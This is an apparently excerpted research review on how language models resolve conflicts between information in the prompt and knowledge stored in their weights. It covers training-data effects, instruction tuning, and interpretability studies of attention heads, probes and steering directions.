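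Models often fail to work out the consequences of a change. *BlindToChange* describes a 2025 study by Li and Goyal in which models memorised an update but still failed questions whose answers depended on it. A model might correctly name a company's new chief executive and then address a letter to the old one. *BlindToChange* itself examines a harder problem, in which an AI agent isn't given the update and has to suspect that its knowledge is out of date before it will search for the change.

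### Renamed and removed functions

Software changes often enough that a coding assistant's training data may describe an interface that no longer exists. Bae and colleagues simulated this with standard Python exercises. They had Llama 3 models solve each exercise, identified the functions and operators in the solution, and then asked the models to solve it again, telling them that one of those functions or operators had been removed or replaced.

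Suppose that the exercise is to return the three highest scores in a list, and the model writes:

```python
def top_three(scores):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]
```

The next prompt states that `sorted` "has been deprecated, but has been replaced with `new_sorted`", which works identically. To follow it, the model only has to change one name:

```python
def top_three(scores):
    return new_sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]
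```

A program that calls only `sorted` counts as using parametric knowledge, and one that calls only `new_sorted` counts as following the prompt. The rest use both functions or neither. To check whether a program that followed the prompt also worked, the researchers made the old function produce an error, made the new name run the original code, and ran the exercise's tests.

| Change described in the prompt | Model size (parameters) | Kept the old function or operator | Followed the prompt | Used both or neither |
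|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 1 billion | 95% | 5% | – |
| Function removed | 8 billion | 83% | 17% | – |
| Function replaced | 1 billion | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| Function replaced | 8 billion | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Operator removed | 1 billion | 95% | 5% | – |
| Operator removed | 8 billion | 89% | 11% | – |

Even the largest model usually kept the old code. The results for removed functions are the clearest, because that prompt stated that the function could "no longer be called". The replacement prompt only described the old function as deprecated, and deprecated functions often keep working for a while, so a model could use one without ignoring the prompt. A program that used neither function may also have complied with the change by solving the exercise another way.

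Bae and colleagues suggest that naming a replacement may do more harm than good, because programs that followed the prompt were then more likely to be wrong. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, naming one mainly added failed attempts to use it, and the share of all programs that followed the prompt and passed the tests was 14% either way. Results from these small 2024 models are weak evidence of how today's coding agents would do, especially since an agent that runs its code would see an error if the old function had been removed.

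The researchers also tried to detect conflicts from the network's internal activity, using a simple classifier called a probe. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of task were almost perfectly accurate in the later layers. The paper's headline figure of 80.65% comes from a harder test, where the probe was trained on factual questions and tested on code. That figure is for the best layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. Most layers scored about 50%, no better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence for a general internal signal of conflict.

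Finally, they tried to change which source a model used by adjusting that internal activity. On the two sets of coding exercises, steering a model towards the prompt worked in only 6% to 24% of the cases where the model had not already followed the prompt. When they used the probe trained on factual questions to steer the largest model's code, the overall success rate across both directions was 12.6%. The abstract calls this figure an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table lists it as the success rate itself.

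## How do model size and training set the balance?

During pretraining, a network has two ways to get better at predicting a word. It can store the relevant fact in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning, or it can learn to find the answer earlier in the same text, which they call in-context learning. A novel's first mention of a minor character's home town is almost impossible to predict, but by the tenth mention the network only has to find it earlier in the text. How much of each kind of learning a network develops depends largely on the statistics of its training text, and post-training can shift the balance.

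### Bursts, rare items and skewed frequencies

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on sequences of handwritten characters with number labels (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*). Each sequence contained eight labelled characters, then one for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the last character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy its label from the sequence.

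One test gave the network unfamiliar characters with random labels of 0 or 1, which required in-context learning. The other used familiar characters with no matching example in the sequence, which required in-weights learning. Making more of the training sequences bursty improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and rare characters. This makes sense because the network has few chances to memorise a rare character, and a burst puts the answer in the same sequence.

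In these experiments, networks did well on both tests only when some characters were much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution, an item's frequency is proportional to 1 ÷ rank^α. With α = 1, roughly the skew of natural languages, the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. At this setting, the network memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. It never memorised the rare ones, and stronger skew reduced in-context learning. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) similarly summarises later work as showing that without rare items, bursts and variety within each class, in-context learning takes far more training to appear, or never does.

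### In-context learning can fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with only bursty sequences and trained for up to 100 times longer. In-context learning appeared and peaked, then in-weights learning replaced it while the training loss (the prediction error that training reduces) kept falling. The replacement was unexpected because copying a label would have solved every training example. It happened at every network depth they tried. Using more characters slowed the decline of in-context learning, moderate skew postponed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

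In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the shift away from in-context learning in a network with only two layers. In the hybrid strategy that replaced it, the network had memorised which label went with each character, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. When the researchers swapped the labels of two examples, the network followed the swapped labels early in training and the memorised ones later.

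The two strategies cooperate as well as compete, which is what "coopetition" means. Both use the network's second layer to copy a label from the sequence to the output. They compete for the first layer, which in-context learning needs to link each label to the character before it. A network trained on data that could be predicted only through in-context learning made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. In-context learning therefore appears early because the slowly forming hybrid supplies the second-layer copying it needs, and it fades because the hybrid eventually predicts better.

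A small mathematical model reproduces this pattern:

loss = (in-context error + μ) × hybrid error + α × competition

Here μ is the error that in-context learning cannot remove, and α sets the penalty for using both strategies at once. If μ is above zero, training eventually settles on the hybrid, because only the hybrid can reduce the loss to zero. If μ is zero, either strategy can do this, and training settles on the faster one.

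This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. The matching example had been a different drawing of the same character, which left some room for error in matching them. When the researchers used the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted, even in a 12-layer network. Ordinary text may be closer to this case, since a name is usually spelled the same way each time. That could help explain why large language models keep the ability through very long training, though these experiments did not test that explanation.

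### Three useful flaws in training text

*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing factual question answering than character labelling does. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. They tested whether the model could recall these facts, whether it could read such facts from the biography of someone new, and which answer it gave when a biography in the prompt contradicted its training.

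They then added three properties of web text that developers often try to remove:

- Repetition within a document. With one paragraph per person, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from the prompt. With two differently worded paragraphs per person, it learned both, and reading came first. In a conflict, however, it consistently followed the prompt, even about people it knew with near certainty.
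- Inconsistency. The researchers changed 1% of the values in the first paragraph, so that copying from it was right only about 99% of the time. Once the model's memory became more reliable than that, it started to favour memory. But it also became much worse at reading about new people.
- Skewed frequencies. When some people appeared far more often than others, the model kept most of its reading ability. In conflicts, it came to favour memory for the most common 5% of people and went on following the prompt for the rarest 5%.

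The table shows how accurately the model could read facts about new people at the end of training.

| Values changed | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With skewed frequencies but without the inconsistencies, the model rarely favoured its memory, however confident it was. Kim and colleagues conclude that all three properties must occur together. That holds for their set-up, but the amounts matter too. With a much stronger skew, or with 100,000 people instead of 50,000, the model failed to develop reliable recall.

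To check the result on real models, the researchers took saved copies of Pythia from different points in its pretraining and asked them about capital cities. Pythia, too, learned to use the prompt before it could reliably recall facts, and when the two conflicted, it favoured the prompt at first and its memory later. It stayed good at answering questions about invented countries from the prompt throughout. OLMo-7B, another open model, developed similarly. This match is encouraging but doesn't show that the same three properties were responsible, since that would take retraining a model of this size without them.

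The finding also doesn't justify keeping duplicate documents in the training data, since removing them leaves repetition within each document intact. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) tested training data in which repeated copies of whole documents made up 10% of the tokens. In the worst case at the largest scale, the model performed no better than one trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computation.

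### A theorem about unusual tasks

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) derives a trade-off mathematically. In its setting, each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn task, such as a linear rule with particular coefficients. A heavy-tailed task distribution produces extreme tasks fairly often, while a light-tailed one almost never does.

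Heavy tails make it easier to identify an unusual task from a few demonstrations, because they give that task a higher prior in the odds rule, so less evidence is needed. But they make it harder to generalise from limited training data, because a few extreme tasks can dominate the sample. The bound on this generalisation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training tasks, so quadrupling the tasks halves the bound. The simplest form of the bound holds with less confidence as the tail gets heavier.

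The generalisation result rests on three main assumptions:

- The tail is not too heavy. At least the average squared size of a task's parameters must be finite.
- Changing one data point has a limited effect on later ones, and similar tasks produce similar data.
- Changing one item in the prompt has a limited effect on the model's predictions, averaged over the sequence.

Azizian and Hasan tested the theory on numerical tasks such as predicting random processes. The theory fits the character experiments, where moderate skew helped in-context learning and extreme skew prevented it. But it concerns how well a model picks up a task and does not predict whether a model will accept a false capital stated in the prompt.

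### Training with more context

When a model sees longer stretches of text during pretraining, it can look up more information in that text and has less need to memorise it. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, pretrained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only how much text the model could see at once. Performance on questions without a supporting passage peaked with a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer windows, even though these used more computation.

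The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each accompanied by eight documents. When more of these documents came from the question's subject, the tuned models did better with helpful documents but worse with no documents or with documents that supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this "context addiction".

A short proof shows that a longer context never increases the minimum information that the weights must hold to reach a given accuracy, because a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof does not show that training finds a solution that stores less. The pretraining result comes from small models and a single collection of books, so it is weak evidence about the right context length for a commercial model.

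### Context-parametric inversion

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning, which should teach a model to use the information a user supplies, does so only at first. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction sets (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat) and tested the models repeatedly during tuning. The tests used altered biographies of 500 real people, passages about fictional world events, and instructions to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

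The context-following rate rose and then fell for every combination of model and training set. When Llama 2 was tuned on TULU, its average rate rose from 30% to 60% and then dropped to around 35%. On the fictional events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading kept improving long after the decline began. Telling the model to prioritize the context did not prevent the decline.

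Goyal and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the decline, mainly with Llama 2 and Alpaca. Removing the 5% of training examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not stop the decline on questions about capitals, so newly memorised facts were not the main cause. Training only on examples that came with a context didn't stop it either. But the decline almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context.

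Their explanation depends on the difference between examples where the context is essential and examples where it repeats what the model already knows. A passage about a stranger called Emmy who plays the violin is essential to a question about Emmy's instrument, while the same passage about Einstein may not be. Tuning then goes through these steps:

1. At the start, the model does badly on the examples where the context is essential. They have the highest loss and dominate the gradient, the combined adjustment that training makes to the weights.
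2. The adjustment makes the model rely more on context, and its loss on these examples falls.
3. The examples that repeat known facts now dominate the gradient. Relying more on memory still makes their answers more probable.
4. The model moves back towards memory, including for facts that were never in the tuning data.

Which example has more influence can change during tuning. An example's push on the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose p is 5% for Emmy and 60% for Einstein, so the pushes are 0.95 and 0.40. If tuning raises p to 95% and 80%, the pushes become 0.05 and 0.20, and the Einstein example has four times as much influence.

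The researchers proved that this reversal occurs in a single-layer network if at least half of the examples need their context. The proof covers only the first two training steps and assumes that training changes only attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. For full-sized models, the best evidence is the filtering experiment.

Kim and colleagues seem to contradict this. They also tuned Pythia 6.9B on TULU, and the share of answers that followed the context in their test on capitals rose from 5% to 78%. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 39% to 72%. But they measured only before and after tuning, so they could not have seen a peak in between. Goyal and colleagues' average for Llama 2 also ended slightly above where it started. A model can therefore rely more on context after instruction tuning than before it, even if it loses much of an earlier gain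 along the way. The length of tuning and the mix of examples may also help explain why Fouilhé and colleagues found opposite effects of post-training in Qwen3 and Ministral-3.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always followed a single false sentence, so the decline is evidently avoidable, at least for simple prompts.

### Chat formatting and lost context awareness

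A model can also miss information in a prompt when nothing contradicts it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most did worse after instruction tuning than before.

Much of the loss came from the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Llama 2 13B retrieved 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Some tuned models did better than their untuned versions once the researchers removed the markers, so tuning had not destroyed the ability to retrieve. With the markers, the models paid less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's. Artificially raising attention to the user's text increased Llama 2 13B's retrieval to 93.8% but slightly lowered its score on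 a harder reading test.

Wang and colleagues blame tuning examples that the model can answer without the user's text, much as Goyal and colleagues do. The two effects still differ, because the inversion concerns which of two answers a model prefers, whereas the retrieval test has only one answer to find. The losses on that test were often small.

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the examples more directly. They tuned three models on the same kind of instructions, either with or without relevant documents. The table gives each version's accuracy when documents were available at test time.

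| Model | Average of 11 test sets: tuned without documents | Tuned with documents | Conflict test: tuned without documents | Tuned with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The gains were largest where the documents contradicted known facts. Without documents at test time, however, the models tuned with them did worse. When Lee and colleagues tuned models on false answers, those trained without documents memorised the falsehoods more strongly and forgot more of what they had known. A document in the training example apparently reduces the need to store the answer, as in the experiments on context addiction. (A later section covers ways to use this in training.)

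### Why do larger models follow some prompts more and others less?

Larger models are better at following reversed labels, but they are also more likely to keep a known fact when the prompt contradicts it. The Llama 3 results of Bae and colleagues show a similar contrast. The largest model accepted far fewer false capitals than the smallest, but it more often stopped using a Python function when told that the function had been removed. The Python result doesn't fit the researchers' general conclusion that larger models align more closely with parametric knowledge.

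Larger models probably rely more on memory for facts in large part because they know the facts better. Among Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that larger ones ended pretraining with a stronger preference for memory, which they attribute to larger models learning facts faster and more reliably. In their experiments with artificial biographies, a single network favoured memory for people who appeared often in the training data and the prompt for those who appeared rarely. How well a model knows a fact can therefore change the balance even when its size stays the same. It is less clear whether size still matters when two models know a fact equally well.

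Reversed labels also require a model to infer a rule from the demonstrations. In tests by Wei and colleagues, small models did this poorly even when the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". Larger models may therefore have stronger priors and still follow the new rule more often, because they learn more from each demonstration.

The odds rule shows that the two trends are compatible. Suppose the odds in favour of existing knowledge are 4 to 1 in a small model and 99 to 1 in a large one. Suppose also that a false sentence favours the context by 8 to 1 in both models, and that each reversed demonstration favours the new rule by 1.05 to 1 in the small model and 1.3 to 1 in the large one.

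| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of accepting one false sentence | 67% | 7% |
| Probability of reversing the label after 32 demonstrations | 54% | 98% |

These numbers are invented, and the effects of real demonstrations don't add up this neatly. Demonstrations also have to be relevant to the right question. Kortukov and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B eight demonstrations of answering from a document, and on two question sets it kept its wrong memorised answers even more often. The demonstrations showed the model what the task was but gave no evidence against the particular facts it had memorised.

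Differences in training can matter as much as size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, which instruction tuning had weakened. This happened at every model size tested, without any reversed labels in the training data. Comparisons between model families therefore can't isolate the effect of size. But training differences are unlikely to explain everything, because the trend for facts also appears within Pythia, whose models of different sizes share the same training data.

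Telling these explanations apart would take one family of models, trained on the same data at several sizes and tested both before and after post-training. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Stronger memories | Size stops mattering for facts that the models know with equal confidence. |
| Better rule inference | Size stops mattering for reversed labels among models that learn "foo" and "bar" equally well. |
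| Different training | Both trends are weak within the family, and post-training changes the results more than size does. |

The artificial biographies would suit the first test because researchers can control how often each fact appears, which lets them match a small model's confidence in one fact to a large model's confidence in another.

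## What happens inside the network during a conflict?

The experiments described so far changed the prompt or the training and then counted the answers. Researchers can also observe and alter a network's internal activity while it processes a conflicting prompt. This requires access to the weights, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small by current standards.

### The path from prompt to answer

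Take the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention block contains several attention heads, each of which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately, and it seems to supply many stored associations, such as the one between Poland and Warsaw. Both parts add their output to the list instead of replacing it:

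state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If London scores 15 and Warsaw 14, London is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable. A head that added 2 to Warsaw's score would make Warsaw 2.7 times as probable as London.

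Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced prompts of this kind through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They switched off parts of the network by setting their output to zero across a few neighbouring layers, and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. The results suggest three stages:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add associations to words such as "Poland". Switching these blocks off had a large effect in early layers and almost none in late ones.
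2. Information about the question moves to the final token. The fact that it asks for a capital arrives first, followed by the name of the country.
3. In the middle and late layers, attention heads bring the candidate answers to the final token.

The researchers then blocked the final token's attention to particular words. When the model would otherwise have given the memorised answer, blocking attention to the false city made that answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made it less probable. The model therefore retrieves "Warsaw" partly through the word "Poland" in the sentence that names London.

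When the prompt also contained a true sentence about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the prompt instead of using the country to retrieve it from its weights. An answer that matches what a model learned in pretraining can therefore still come from the prompt.

### Reading the intermediate layers

The logit lens applies the network's final conversion step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens would score highest at that point. Fouilhé and colleagues used it on their 31 models and found that the memorised and context answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that the two answers began to separate after the fifth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

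The earlier layers may still matter, because the logit lens detects only information that the final conversion step can already decode, and its results can be misleading in early layers. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found almost no signal in the first 15 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, while the last layer produced about half of the final scores. They suspect that the model uses some process their method does not capture.

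### Heads that favour memory or context

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head adds to Warsaw's score relative to London's. Yu and colleagues did this for all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B and found that some consistently favoured the memorised answer and others the context answer. They named the two groups memory heads and in-context heads (now usually "context heads").

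Later layers might cancel out what a head adds, so this calculation can't show whether the heads affected the answer. To test that, the researchers multiplied the heads' output by a constant. Multiplying one memory head by −0.7, which reverses its contribution and makes it smaller, raised the share of context answers from 26% to 86% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%, and adjusting a context head had weaker effects in both directions.

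The head can clearly control the answer to questions about capitals, but it may not control the use of memorised facts in general. The words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, so it may mainly supply place names. When Yu and colleagues applied the same adjustment to facts on other subjects, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer context answers and more invalid ones.

### Recall by suppressing the copy

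Ortu and colleagues used a wider range of facts, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of cases. Two attention heads supplied about 70% of the total push against it. They attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than promoting "Apple". At least in this model, apparent recall of the true answer results largely from suppressing the copying of the false one.

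To test this, the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five. Dotsinski and colleagues later confirmed the main results and tried the same approach on a newer model.

| Model | Change | Memorised answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Five times as much attention to the false answer in two heads | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | The same in three heads | 30% | 50% |
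| Llama 3.1 8B | The same in two heads, or one context head switched off | 15% | 22% |

The prompt's format accounts for part of the effect. Its second sentence repeats the first verbatim, which makes copying easy. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked a question instead ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer about half the time without any adjustment.

That version also provides good evidence for suppression. Across 4,329 questions, the adjustment cut the number of context answers from 2,171 to 175, but memorised answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The other 1,400 or so responses gave neither answer, which suggests the heads had suppressed the context answer ("Google") without always replacing it with the memorised one ("Apple").

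The results also depend on which facts are tested. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where the product's name often includes its maker, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, the false answer still won after the adjustment. Different subjects seemed to involve slightly different heads.

Parts of the network other than attention heads also suppress copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied "entropy neurons", a small set of units in the last layer's feed-forward block, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It reports that switching these neurons off changed which source the model used, with an effect in the top 1% of the control results, and concludes that they normally inhibit copying from the context.

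### Do the two kinds of head survive?

The best evidence for two kinds of head comes from Jin and colleagues. They measured each head's effect with path patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. They first ran the normal conflicting prompt, then a version with the false city replaced by a placeholder. They then ran the normal prompt again, with one head's activity taken from the second run and every other head's from the first. Any change in the answer's probability must come from that one head.

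Switching off the heads that worked against memory raised the average share of memorised answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models. Switching off those that worked against the context raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Switching off heads chosen using capital cities also had the expected effect on other relations, though often a smaller one. For questions about which country something belongs to, GPT-2 XL's share of memorised answers rose from 37% to 51%. Jin and colleagues did not test whether switching off the heads damaged the models' other abilities.

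Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can change with the prompt. They switched off individual heads in Google's Gemma-2b and compared the effects when the prompt contained a single false sentence about a capital and when it contained a fluent passage making the same false claim. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's false answer in the single-sentence test.

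| Head removed | Change in probability of the context answer: one false sentence | Fluent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 points | +8 points |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 points | −13 points |

Two of the four heads therefore worked against the context answer in one kind of prompt and for it in the other. Li, Chen and Tong describe this as a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, in which the same influential head contributes to both. They call all four "context heads", but by Jin and colleagues' definition, a head is a memory head if removing it favours the context.

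The effects of changing individual heads also did not add up. With the fluent passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 3%. Changing the most helpful head raised it to 12%, and changing the top three raised it to 24%. Changing the top ten raised it to only 14%, even though each of those changes helped on its own. This is probably because changing an early head also changes the input to every later one.

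The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the distinction between memory heads and context heads. Several intervention studies have confirmed that a few heads can have large effects on the outcome for a given kind of prompt. But "memory head" and "context head" describe what a head does in those prompts, not a fixed role. The detailed evidence that heads change roles comes mainly from one small model, though the differences between subject areas in GPT-2 also suggest that they do.

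### A direction that controls the source

If heads change roles, a signal from earlier in the network may determine which role they play. Minder, Du and colleagues looked for such a signal in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same false statement and question, but one instructed the model to ignore the context and the other to rely on it alone. Any difference in the model's internal activity within a pair must therefore come from the instruction.

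The researchers then used activation patching, which inserts activity from one run of the model into another. Transferring the attention output of layers 12 to 16 at the final token was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. The context answer became probable only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode which source to use and that later layers retrieve the answer from that source.

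They found that a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 carries most of this signal. If u is a list of numbers of length 1 that represents the direction, the intervention is:

new state = old state − (u · old state) × u + c × u

The first two terms remove the state's component along u, and the last term sets that component to a chosen value, c. If each state had only two numbers and u were (1, 0), a state of (2, 5) would become (6, 5) for context or (−6, 5) for memory, and the second number would stay the same. The real model has 4,096 numbers per state, and the researchers did use 6 and −6 as the values of c.

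To test the direction, Minder and colleagues removed the written instruction and set c by hand. They counted a case as correct only if the model gave the context answer when c was 6 and the memorised answer when c was −6. The trained model was correct in 83% of cases, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction worked in 73% of cases in the original Instruct model, which had never been trained on the task. In the base model, it worked well with ten demonstrations in the prompt but never without them. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

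This could explain why heads change roles. If a signal from the middle layers determines what later layers retrieve, the same head could supply "Warsaw" in one case and "London" in another. Minder and colleagues suspect that layer 24 works this way. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies tested whether the role-changing heads in Gemma-2b respond to such a direction.

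The result also shows why the logit lens can be misleading. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 12 to 16 can determine whether the answer comes from the prompt or from pretrained knowledge before either city's score has risen much. However, the direction came from prompts with explicit instructions. Setting it to 6 or −6 shows that it can control the answer, but not that it normally decides the answer when the prompt gives no instruction.

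### Predicting the source with a probe

The coding study described earlier trained probes on a network's internal activity to detect conflicts. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) instead trained probes to predict whether the model was about to use its pretrained knowledge or the information in the prompt.

The experiments used four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a statement such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", followed by an unfinished sentence about the same fact. The probes were tested on kinds of fact, subjects and answers that were not in their training data. The best accuracy was 87%, at layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful activity came from the words that state the relation, such as "is a citizen of". Probes also did better than chance using activity from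 the false answer itself, before the model had read the rest of the prompt.

As a control, the researchers trained probes on the prompt's first token, which comes before any contradiction. These probes performed at chance, as expected. But the control doesn't fully rule out that the successful probes detect how familiar the subject is to the model. A model is more likely to keep its memorised answer about a famous person, and the first token often contains only part of the person's name.

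A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Tighidet and colleagues did not test whether changing the activity changed the answer, so their result is a correlation. The experiments that scaled heads or set the direction by hand provide the causal evidence. Interventions also have a weakness, because reversing a head or setting an extreme value can put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

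### Late neurons and misleading demonstrations

Most of this work uses prompts with one false sentence. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used prompts from a benchmark described in the next section, each with several demonstrations that follow the same false rule. They searched layers 24 to 35 of Qwen3-4B-Base for feed-forward neurons that were more active with the demonstrations than without them and that directly favoured the false answer. The strongest candidates were in layers 33 to 35.

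The researchers selected the neurons using 486 false theories and tested them on another 209. They kept the demonstrations in the prompt but reset the chosen neurons to the activity they had when the demonstrations were absent. Resetting the top 5 neurons moved the model towards the true answer by 0.024, the top 20 by 0.047 and the top 50 by 0.069. Resetting matched random neurons had almost no effect.

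The evidence is causal, but the effect is tiny. If these figures are differences in logits, the largest multiplies the odds of the true answer by e^0.069, or about 1.07. The neurons can therefore account for only a small part of the demonstrations' influence. Li, Liu and colleagues say that earlier layers may also be involved. Attention heads probably contribute as well. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found attention heads that promoted wrong predictions when the context was misleading.

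### Real facts, long documents and reasoning

Results from invented conflicts may not carry over to real ones. *Where Knowledge Collides* tested this for intra-memory conflicts, where the training data contained two competing answers. The researchers trained one copy of a model on contradictory texts and another on the same texts without the contradictions, then inserted activity from the second copy into the first. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the activity in the most effective attention layer flipped 59% of answers about invented people but only 27% about real facts. In OPT-2.7B, the figures were 67% and 30%. Attention heads that specialised in one of the competing facts were much rarer for real conflicts, and the researchers found no single circuit that handled them all.

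Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B process contradictions between documents. The models' internal activity differed between prompts with and without a conflict, and different kinds of conflict became detectable at different depths in the network. But detecting a conflict internally did not ensure a good answer. Of seven models tested on working out which line of reasoning was sound, the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right only 44% of the time.

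The order of the documents also affected the output. When Llama summarized documents about different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the total influence on the summary. The prompts averaged about three documents, so an equal share would have been about a third. This conflict is between documents rather than between context and memory, but a model reading retrieved pages will often face both kinds of conflict.

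Minder and colleagues also found that their direction was less effective when the model had to work out the answer from the context instead of copying it. For example, if the prompt states that 5 = 9, then (5 + 1) ÷ 2 should come to 5 instead of 3. To get this right, the model has to combine the new value from the prompt with the arithmetic it learned in pretraining, so it can't rely on just one of them.

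A model that writes out its reasoning also adds to its own context. Once it has written "Warsaw" in a reasoning trace, it may copy the name from there, as GPT-2 XL did when the prompt contained a true sentence. If so, the outcome would depend largely on which city the trace mentions first, and heads identified from one-word answers might matter only when the model writes that first name. Researchers could test this by blocking the final answer's attention to each city's name in the trace.

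## When should a model trust the prompt over its own knowledge?

A prompt can contain either a correction or a mistake, so counting how often a model answers from the prompt can't show when it should. There are three main views: the model should rely on the information in the prompt, weigh how reliable each source is, or follow the user's instruction about which source to use.

### The case for each view

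Users usually put a document in a prompt because they want the model to use it. The document is often newer than the training data, and it may be the only source on a private matter such as a contract. Li, Liu and colleagues observe that research on knowledge conflicts has typically assumed that context should override memory. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 47% of 1,294 questions correctly from memory and 94% when given a correct document. On questions about recent news, its accuracy rose from 9% to 97%.

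These arguments are weaker when retrieval software chose the document, since the user may never have seen it. A new document can also be wrong, and models may already give recency too much weight. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicts between written summaries, numerical data and the output of external tools. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability.

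Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *To Trust or Not to Trust?* that models should have "situated faithfulness", which means adjusting their trust in a document according to their confidence in both the document and their own knowledge. The goal is to answer correctly whether the document is right or wrong.

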